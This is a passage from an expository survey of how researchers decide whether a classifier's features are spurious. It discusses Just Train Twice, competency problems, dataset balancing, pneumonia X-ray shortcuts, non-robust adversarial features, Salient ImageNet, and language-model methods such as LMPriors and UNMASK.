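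The researchers could therefore test the model by stretching the heights of the test functions unevenly while keeping their order. When they ran both programs again, the programs' relative performance was unchanged on all 240 functions, so a model that used only relevant information should have made the same predictions as before. But the full model's R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model limited to the 36 features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 both times. The full model had thus relied on the other 23 features, and its higher score on the original functions had hidden this.

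The result is unusually clear because the researchers knew how the two programs work. For search programs that do use the size of the differences, stretching also changes performance, so the same test can't show that the features are spurious. No one could apply the definition to training data alone, because it refers to deployment, and the researchers themselves chose the rubber ruler as a stand-in for deployment. They also point out that one feature may mix information the programs use with information they ignore, in which case neither "spurious" nor "relevant" fits the whole feature.

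### Ease of learning

A criterion based on ease of learning does not require environments. It relies on the pattern Sagawa and colleagues found in Waterbirds, where the network seemed to learn the scenery before the birds. If a model learns shortcuts first, the examples it gets wrong early in training should be those in which the shortcut fails, and an algorithm can collect them without knowing what the shortcut is.

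Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this idea into a simple procedure:

1. Train an ordinary model, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Collect all the training examples that this model gets wrong. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which every example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a second model on the new set in the ordinary way, and keep only this one.

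If the network memorised the exceptions, the error set would be empty, so training stops early. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the training data gave the best results.

Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on four datasets: Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs of CelebA, pairs of sentences in which negation words correlate with contradiction (MultiNLI), and online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity (CivilComments). The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last row shows group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so Liu and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

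| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But its average accuracy is somewhat lower than that of ordinary training, for example 93.3% instead of 97.3% on Waterbirds.

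Learning from Failure, an earlier method by other researchers, trains its two models side by side. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the first model has a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, which pushes it further towards the shortcut. The second model gives each example the weight

W = log f_B / (log f_B + log f_D)

where f_B and f_D are the probabilities that the first and second model assign to the correct label. If the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, an example gets a weight of 0.77 when the first model gives it 0.1, but only 0.13 when the first model gives it 0.9. So the second model learns mostly from what the first one finds hard.

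On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group that ordinary training handles worst, but those pictures made up only 19.1% of the set. From the figures that Liu and colleagues report, one can calculate that landbirds on water made up about 27%, and waterbirds on water slightly more than half. The background gives the right answer for waterbirds on water, so the shortcut cannot explain why the model misclassified them. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did so because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data.

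These pictures were also useful, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them. Some of the method's success may therefore come from giving the rarer label more weight, which requires no theory of shortcuts. On the online comments, balancing the labels alone did about as well as group DRO. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also lists balancing classes as one simple way to improve accuracy across groups.

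### The group labels in the validation set

Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by trying several settings and keeping those with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate batch of examples used for making such choices. They needed group labels to calculate this accuracy, so someone had to record whether the bird in each validation picture was on land or water.

The procedure works poorly without those labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are lower than those for ordinary training in the table, although they had used group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training too. Learning from Failure dropped further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

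Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation pictures, but this depended on what the labels recorded. The pictures differ in lighting, bird size and countless other ways, and somebody chose to label the background. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner must already be aware of a spurious correlation to define the groups. The method therefore still needs outside knowledge, though only a little and at a late stage. The person who defines the groups judges that the feature is spurious, and the algorithm finds the examples that need more weight.

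Many methods for correcting shortcuts still need group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several, and all but one require them. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, try to do without them. They look for examples from different classes that a trained model gives the same answer for, such as a waterbird and a landbird when it calls both "waterbird". Then they search the model's internal representations of these examples for a shared feature that is enough to produce that answer. They treat whatever they find as a shortcut and retrain the model's last layer not to use it.

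This replaces the group labels with the assumption that whatever leads a model to confuse two classes is irrelevant to both. The assumption is correct for a landbird on a lake, but a model might also mistake a landbird for a gull because their beaks look alike. The beak is a relevant feature that the model has not learned in enough detail.

### When the easy feature is the relevant one

Two mathematical results from 2026 help to show when shortcuts come first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network and proves that it learns the spurious feature faster early in training if

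βₛ · (2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and the relevant feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. In Waterbirds α is 95%, so the bracket equals 0.9, and in this simplified setting the background would have to be at least 11% stronger than the bird for the condition to hold. If the relevant feature is strong enough, the condition fails, and the theorem gives no reason to suspect that what the network learns first is spurious.

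*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the proper rule is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The data also contain a shortcut that predicts the label by itself. The paper proves that standard training favours the shortcut, and that the shortcut makes an otherwise sufficient amount of data too little to learn XOR. It nonetheless calls the assumption that spurious features are learned faster "tenuous". In its example, the shortcut is learned first because it was designed to be simpler than the rule.

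In real data, a simple rule can be the correct one. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from grammar, where the task is to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. But if the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", as in "They have photographs of birds", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, apart from some archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. A model could learn this rule from a handful of examples, and it should. An algorithm that flagged every easy rule as suspect would flag this one too, although grammarians would defend it, and would give extra weight to the odd exceptions.

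### Independence

For most word features, Gardner and colleagues are much stricter. They argue that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in positive reviews, but a reader who understands English does not decide on that word alone, because the reviewer may have written "not amazing" or may be sarcastic. Since the meaning of a text comes from how its words combine, they conclude, a single word should carry no information about the label. For a task with k labels, this means that

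p(y | xᵢ) = 1/k for every word xᵢ and every label y

They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. They admit that a system meant only to sort film reviews would benefit from using the word "amazing", but they are concerned with datasets meant to test whether a machine understands language.

People who write or collect examples tend to violate the condition without noticing. To model this, the team imagines someone who draws texts from a perfectly balanced source with two labels. Whenever a text contains a certain word and has a negative label, this person throws it away with probability r and draws again. Among the texts that contain the word, the share with a positive label is then

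p = 1 / (2 − r)

Without such a preference, r is 0 and the share is one half. If the person rejects half of these negative texts, the share rises to two thirds. More data from the same person makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it.

To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and p₀ the share expected by chance. Then

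z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

measures how far the observed share is from chance, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. They applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels. The second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither, so p₀ is 1/3.

If a word has one of these labels 40% of the time and occurs 100 times, dividing the difference from one third (0.067) by the standard error (0.047) gives a z of about 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. If the word occurs 10,000 times, z is about 14. SNLI contains some 28,000 different words, and testing that many would make a few look suspicious by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that has the label 40% of the time would cross it after roughly 1,200 occurrences.

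Many words crossed the new test's threshold. Earlier researchers had looked for words with a very uneven distribution, such as "nobody", which nearly always goes with contradiction. The new test also picked out very common words with a slight imbalance, such as "for" and "to" in sentence pairs with neither entailment nor contradiction.

The team also checked whether models rely on these correlations. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and fed them one at a time to a model trained on SNLI. The predicted probability of the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was only 2.2 points for a second model on a dataset about a hundredth the size. The researchers warn that single words are very unnatural inputs, and that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

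The criterion can also guide repairs to a dataset. A common remedy is to have people slightly edit existing examples and relabel them. The team calculates that this removes the correlations if, for each word, the edits change the label about half the time, assuming that edits to different words are independent. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the typical rate was 43%, and nearly every word passed the test after editing. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were no weaker than before. That makes sense, because a word that stays in the text when the label flips becomes a predictor of the opposite label.

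### What the test takes for granted

A high z means that a word and a label occur together more often than expected by chance. Judging that they shouldn't also requires the premise that words mean little on their own. Gardner and colleagues did not derive this premise from any dataset. It is a claim about how language works, and they make an exception to it. "Have" followed by "of" stands out in their plot of the statistics, but they excuse it in a footnote because they know English grammar. Another word pair could have the same z without a similar reason to excuse it.

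The premise is also hard to apply to other kinds of data. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranks groups of features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In recordings of people acting out emotions, facial expressions and superficial visual details were about equally informative. In data on films, surface appearance was more informative about genre than several relevant features. The paper concludes that mutual information alone cannot distinguish relevant features from spurious ones. Treating every correlation as spurious would not help either, because it would also exclude the facial expressions.

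### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner and colleagues' reasoning about single words and examine its consequences. Their example is a tiny dataset for classifying remarks as positive or negative.

| Use | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | Positive |
| Training | very bad | Negative |
| Training | not good | Negative |
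| Training | not bad | Positive |
| Test | not very good | Negative |
| Test | good | Positive |

In the training examples, each of the four words appears once with each label, so the dataset passes the independence criterion. A model could learn what "not" does, but it could also memorise the four pairs of words. It would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" alone. The pairs have become shortcuts, as single words were before. Removing them would require balancing pairs as well, and then longer phrases.

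Balancing the pairs creates the opposite problem, which Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate with XOR. (The four training phrases have the same structure, since reversing either word of a phrase reverses the label.)

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the left half, neither digit alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. The right half repeats each pair with an extra symbol and the opposite label. Each pair now appears equally often with 0 and 1, so a model that uses only pairs can't learn to predict the label. A model could still do so by also using the extra symbol, so balancing every combination would mean balancing triples too. If the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words removes every pattern,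 including those that carry meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep enough to learn from.

Dataset makers began to filter out examples that a model solved too easily. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, the first models scored 47%, but a larger one soon scored 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky read this as an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations and stronger filters then remove them. The scores alone do not prove this, because a larger model might also have more common sense.

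Their other objection is that balancing would remove information needed to understand language. Speakers leave out most of what listeners can fill in for themselves, so understanding them depends on knowing what is usually the case. For example, people are usually happy when they receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. Both correlations have exceptions, since the gift may be a disappointment and the elephant may be a calf. In a dataset that satisfied the independence criterion completely, "gift" would appear as often with sadness as with joy, so a model trained on it would not learn to predict one over the other.

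Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore argue that some of the correlations that Gardner and colleagues call spurious are common sense. In their view, a model should keep these correlations as a fallback for when the context gives no further information, and should learn to recognise the contexts that override them. If they are right, an algorithm that removes every correlation between a word and a label would also remove some of the knowledge that people use to judge whether a feature is spurious.

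## The view that the answer depends on what the model is for

Steinmann and colleagues give an example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* in which the developers want the bird model to classify pictures by habitat instead of by the kind of bird. The water then becomes relevant and the beak spurious, although the pictures have not changed.

In the Waterbirds dataset, this change of task would also change the labels of the 240 mismatched pictures, because a duck in a forest, for example, would now count as a landbird. If the developers removed those pictures, the remaining 4,555 would have the same labels under both tasks. One team could then train a model to recognise birds and another could train a model to recognise habitats on identical data, but they would need opposite verdicts on whether the background is spurious.

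As in the stop-sign example, even someone with complete knowledge of the world would have to ask what the model is for before judging whether a feature is spurious. Supporters of this view therefore agree that the judgement requires outside knowledge, but they think the indispensable part of that knowledge is what people want from the model.

### Four reasons to object to a correlation

Developers rarely describe a model's purpose in enough detail to settle whether each feature is spurious or relevant. Bell and Wang surveyed how researchers judge correlations in practice. They searched the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF.

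They screened a random 200 of these by hand and discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those that use "shortcut" for a type of connection inside a neural network. They added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies to the remaining 49. Both researchers read these 65 papers independently, noted how each explained what was wrong with a correlation, and compared their notes until they had a shared list of categories. They then went through the other 513 papers with an assistant and found 222 relevant ones, for a total of 287.

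They call their four categories "pragmatic frames". A paper can use more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Frame | Which correlations should a model use? | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Those that hold on data it has not seen | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those that are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
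| Human-likeness | Those that a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | Those in which one thing causes the other | 12 | 4% |

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". The counts alone don't establish this, because people can object to the same feature for different reasons. The article also gives no figure for how often the coders agreed, so the smaller differences between the frames may not mean much. The causal definition is clearly rare, however.

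A better argument for their conclusion is that each frame requires a further choice. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so anyone who cares about generalization has to decide which new data matter. A correlation might hold in another city but not on another continent. Anyone who wants a model to be human-like has to decide which humans it should resemble, since some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies. Human-likeness may also be the wrong goal for a medical system that is supposed to outperform doctors.

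Harm also needs to be defined. In the CelebA photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and researchers call gender a spurious feature for hair colour because it is a protected attribute. But Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm through how it represents people.

### The metal token and the chest tube

Bell and Wang illustrate the frames with the metal token on chest X-rays. They ask whether the model is flawed because the token is irrelevant to pneumonia, because it won't help at other hospitals, because a doctor wouldn't use it, or because relying on it could harm a patient.

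*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both places scored 0.931 on that test set but only 0.815 in Indiana.

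The token comes from a different experiment, in which the team trained another network to identify the hospital. This network was right on over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and its heatmaps show that it was responding to the token. The token was a relevant feature for that network, because its task was to tell hospitals apart, and is spurious only for the pneumonia task.

Zech and colleagues showed that pneumonia networks exploit differences between hospitals. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half. When the rate was 5% in both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The network could have exploited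 these differences without using the token, however. In a sample of NIH images, any one of about 36 of the 49 regions, on average, was enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

If the model is meant to diagnose pneumonia at any hospital, all four frames reject the token, so the choice of frame doesn't matter. A chest tube is harder to judge. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues note that the tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. A network might learn to detect the tube and miss the collapse, which can be harder to see. Suppose an emergency department wants to use this network to find patients who need treatment.

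| Frame | Metal token as a sign of pneumonia | Chest tube as a sign of a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Spurious, because the link fails at other hospitals | Acceptable, if other hospitals use the same treatment |
| Human-likeness | Spurious, because a doctor would not diagnose from it | Acceptable, because a doctor could infer the condition from it |
| Relevance | Spurious, because it has nothing to do with the lungs | Depends on whether the task is to recognise the condition or to find untreated cases |
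| Harmfulness | Spurious, because patients elsewhere may get the wrong diagnosis | Spurious, because untreated patients have no tube and the network may miss them |

Whether the tube is spurious depends on what the model is for, so counting the frames under which it is acceptable would be a poor way to decide. The department needs to find people whom nobody has treated yet, and the tube is useless for that. A historian of medicine looking for old cases of collapsed lung in an archive could reasonably rely on it. As with the asthma pattern, a test for stability across hospitals would give the same result for both uses.

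Stable correlations can also be harmful outside medicine. Bell and Wang point out that online abuse disproportionately targets many minority groups, so mentions of these groups predict toxic comments. A content filter that relied on this correlation would also penalise harmless comments, such as someone mentioning that they are gay. The same correlation might be useful to a sociologist estimating which online forums have the most abuse.

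### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied predictive patterns that, unlike a token or a tube, people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In a famous case, a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after changes that no person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had treated such errors as oddities of the network or accidents of the training sample.

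To make this precise, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *useful* if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. In other words, f tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. It is *robust* if it remains useful after the worst change that an adversary could make:

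E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to the image, typically ones too small to notice. A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse its relation to the label.

To test whether such features exist in real datasets, the team proceeded as follows:

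1. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat. To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

If the first network's mistakes were only quirks, the new network should learn nothing that helps it recognise real cats. The table shows the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

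| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, with a random new class for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, with the same new class for every image of an original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score about 10%. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network must therefore have learned some pattern in the invisible changes that also occurs in real photographs.

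Some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this possibility in a footnote, and such examples don't undermine their finding that there are useful patterns people can't see.

Whether those patterns are spurious is harder to say. They predict labels on new photographs from the same collection, so they pass the usual test of generalization, though they stop predicting labels correctly if someone tampers with the images. They fail the test of human-likeness, because no person would use them. The test of relevance is hard to apply at all, because developers can neither include nor exclude a feature they have never noticed.

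Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They think people object to the invisible patterns because of a human idea of which images are similar. People who want models to reflect that idea will have to build it into the training.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers have been too quick to divide patterns into signal and noise. He proposes a third category, artefacts, which can be useful for prediction but arise partly from how someone records or processes the data. For example, a lens flare helps locate the sun in a photograph, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the sun.

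Buckner also gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, he had visual migraines only when cycling through a particular forest, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw therefore predicted the forest perfectly, but they were not part of it.

The Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics is similar. Adding up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump produces an overshoot next to the jump. More waves make the overshoot narrower, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump but misleading for measuring the signal's height there.

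Buckner thinks that whether something is an artefact can depend on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so they aren't artefacts there. Buckner also doesn't infer that a pattern is an artefact just because people can't perceive it. For example, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people.

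Buckner suggests three ways to investigate an unfamiliar pattern. Researchers can look for its cause, as they did when they traced the checkerboard marks in some computer-generated images to a setting in the network. They can check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They can also intervene and see what changes. Medication would remove the shapes Buckner sees during a migraine without changing the forest he is looking at. If altering a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact.

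The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues provides some evidence of the second kind, since networks of several designs learned from images altered to fool only one. But the original photographs were the same for every network, so the networks could all have picked up the same flaw in how people collected the photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset.

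Even if we could fully explain a pattern, we would still have to decide whether a model should use it. An app that sorts holiday photographs could benefit from patterns that people can't see. Relying on them would be riskier in a face-recognition system at a border, because some travellers have a reason to deceive it. In one experiment that Buckner describes, glasses with a printed pattern led a network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

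### Whether people agree in practice

If verdicts depend on purpose, people with the same purpose should agree more often than people with different ones. Singla and Feizi (2021) ran the closest thing to a large test in *Salient ImageNet*, paying online workers to sort the features that an image network uses.

Singla and Feizi chose 232 classes from ImageNet, such as dog breeds and household objects, and picked the five units inside the network that contributed most to each class, for a total of 1,160 features. For each feature, workers saw the five images that activated the unit most strongly, with their heatmaps, and a definition and sample photographs of the class. They then decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Each feature was supposed to get five answers. If most workers chose "separate object" or "background", Singla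 and Feizi counted the feature as spurious, and otherwise as "core", their word for relevant.

Based on the workers' answers, 160 features counted as spurious and 1,000 as core. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the project to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and raised the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each for the extension, or about five answers for each of the 3,840 new features. The figures for the original project are harder to reconcile, because Singla and Feizi report 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each, which would be only one answer per feature.

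Singla and Feizi don't report how often the workers agreed. Five workers choosing between two verdicts always produce a majority, and the totals count a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous verdict. The paper includes the workers' reasons for two features, the legs of a barn spider and the feathers of a grouse. All the workers called them part of the animal, but these are easy cases. Other researchers could calculate the rate of agreement from the anonymised answers, which Singla and Feizi released.

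The paper's figure of 95% measures whether the heatmaps were consistent, not whether people agreed on what was spurious. It comes from a separate study in which workers compared heatmaps for images that activated a unit strongly with heatmaps for images that activated it less strongly. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers thought that both sets highlighted the same thing. The extension's figures of 96.5% for core features and 86.8% for spurious ones also come from a check of the heatmaps.

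The features were also easier to judge than many others. Singla and Feizi used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because its units tend to respond to things people can recognise. They acknowledge that their approach might miss features that have no particular location in the image, such as gender.

### Dogs' legs and bees' flowers

Whether workers judged a feature spurious depended on the definition they were given. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because one can still recognise a dog without seeing its legs. The researchers wanted limbs to count as core, so they changed the question to whether the feature is part of the object, which reversed the verdict.

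The final instructions also gave "flower in the background of bee" as an example of background. A worker who labelled the flowers around another insect as background may simply have been following the instructions.

Bell and Wang dispute this way of judging flowers. Besides objecting that relevance is left undefined, they argue that the usual focus on objects comes from image classification, which gives each picture a single label. Their own example is an ImageNet photograph of a person proudly posing with a catch, labelled "tench", a freshwater fish. Only the fish matters for the label, but the photographer presumably cared about the person too. Similarly, an ecologist who studies pollination would want a model to identify which flower a bee is visiting.

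Both sides accept that flowers often appear with insects and that a flower is not part of a bee. They disagree about whether being part of the object is the right test. The test is sensible for naming the insect in a picture, since a bee is still a bee when it lands on a window. But it doesn't always match how people recognise things. The workers judged all five features spurious for three of the original classes, including "space bar", but a person would probably also identify a space bar by the keys around it.

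Common sense may not settle such cases, because it is unclear how much of it people share. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) develop a way to measure this, which they note researchers had not done before. They applied it to ratings from 2,046 participants, according to *Commonsensicality*, a summary from Watts's own laboratory, CSSLab. Watts told SciTechDaily that people often feel strongly about what is common sense but "very often disagree with each other about what it says".

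That finding counts against the assumption that one annotator's common sense can stand in for everybody's, but it doesn't show how often people disagree about features. The study covered many kinds of beliefs, including whether all people are created equal, and people are likely to disagree more about that than about whether a lake is part of a duck.

### Once the purpose is fixed

A critic could accept all these examples and still think they change little. Once the developers have said what the model is for, whether a feature serves that purpose is usually a matter of fact. It is a fact, for example, that patients with an untreated collapsed lung don't have chest tubes. The ecologist and the person naming insects don't disagree about the flower, because they are asking different questions. The critic would conclude from the reversed bird task that developers should write down the task before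 anyone looks for shortcuts.

*Salient ImageNet* is consistent with this reply but can't confirm it. Its workers answered a factual question about whether something was part of an object, and the researchers converted the answers into verdicts. The example of the dog's limbs suggests that much of the apparent disagreement could disappear once everyone uses the same definition. But without agreement figures, nobody can tell whether "most verdicts" are matters of fact or only the easy ones are. A better test would be to show several groups of annotators the same features and tell each group a different purpose for the model. If the reply is right, most disagreement should be between groups rather than within them.

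A stated purpose can also be ambiguous. "Detect pneumonia" doesn't specify whether the model may use the patient's location. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards were positive for pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify which of the two departments an X-ray came from with 100% accuracy, partly because they used different scanners. A doctor might reasonably take the department into account when estimating a patient's risk, but it is a spurious feature if the doctor wants the model to assess only the lungs. The hospital can resolve the ambiguity by describing the task more precisely.

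Values are harder to settle in this way. Bell and Wang consider an image generator that is asked for a picture of a nurse. Most nurses are women, and the generator's users could all agree on that and all want a picture of a nurse, but still disagree about whether the results should reflect the profession as it is or as it might become. Someone has to make that choice before anyone can say whether gender is a spurious feature, and learning more about nurses won't settle it.

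## The view that language models can supply the missing knowledge

Some researchers accept that judging whether a feature is spurious requires outside knowledge, but no longer think this knowledge has to come from a person. They agree with Müller and colleagues that a classifier trained on one dataset has little knowledge of the world, but a large language model has much broader training. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes medical textbooks, bird guides and descriptions of how people collect data. If it can apply what it has learned, it could pick out the spurious features from a list, much as a doctor or an annotator would. Developers would still have to decide what the classifier is for, but they could state that in the language model's prompt.

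### Asking GPT-3 about column names

*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) tried using GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, to supply the missing knowledge. In the paper's example, an algorithm that predicts people's commute times finds that knowing their favourite colour helps. Anyone who reads that column's name will suspect a coincidence, but standard algorithms use only the values in the column.

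The team gave GPT-3 the name and description of one feature at a time, along with a description of the task and a few solved examples. GPT-3 had to answer Y if the feature was important for the prediction and N if it was not. The team then compared the probabilities of the two answers:

score = log p(Y | c) − log p(N | c)

Here c is the prompt. If GPT-3 gives Y a probability of 0.8 and N a probability of 0.1, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. The team kept every feature whose score exceeded a chosen threshold, without giving GPT-3 the data itself.

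In one test, Choi and colleagues mixed the columns of pairs of unrelated datasets to see whether GPT-3 could separate them. It perfectly separated three of the four pairs, including house prices and wine quality. The fourth pair was breast cancer data and census records. Mixing these lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 85.1%, and keeping only the features GPT-3 selected restored it to 89.4%.

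GPT-3 kept a few census columns for the breast cancer task, including gender and age. Both matter for breast cancer, but in the mixed table they described people other than the patients. The choice was reasonable given the column names, and only someone who knew how the table was made could have corrected it.

In a second test, GPT-3 selected 59 of 281 census columns for predicting whether a Californian's commute takes more than 20 minutes. One type of classifier improved from 74% accuracy with all the columns to 83% with the selected ones. Another improved only from 94% to 95%, and a purely statistical selection method did equally well. Accuracy that high is a little suspicious, because the same classifier reached only 64% with 16 columns that earlier researchers had chosen. Some of the other columns may nearly determine the commute time, as the times of leaving home and arriving at work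 would. Keeping such columns would have been correct, because the team had asked which features help the prediction, not which ones a commuting model ought to use.

The most impressive result is that GPT-3, given only the names and descriptions of two quantities, identified which one causes the other in 83.5% of cases. An algorithm that used only the measurements was right in 58.7% of cases, and a combination of the two was right in 84.5%. These pairs had been public for years, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-3's training data. Choi and colleagues themselves warned that a badly written prompt could bring a language model's biases into the selection of features.

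### How UNMASK works

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a much more complete system for text classifiers. Where LMPriors stops at selecting features, UNMASK also tests whether a trained classifier relies on them. It has four stages:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, receives training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns that might be spurious, and writes each as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
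2. Software removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that go with a particular label.
3. GPT-4o makes counterfactual edits, rewriting examples so that a pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. If the classifier's answers shift, it relies on the pattern.
4. The code sorts the training examples into groups with and without each confirmed pattern, and the researchers use these groups to retrain the classifier.

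The code makes the later stages possible, because the same line can count a pattern in the dataset, check that an edit has removed it, and define the groups. A person can also read the code and dispute it, whereas Just Train Twice creates a set of examples to emphasise from which nobody can tell what the shortcut is.

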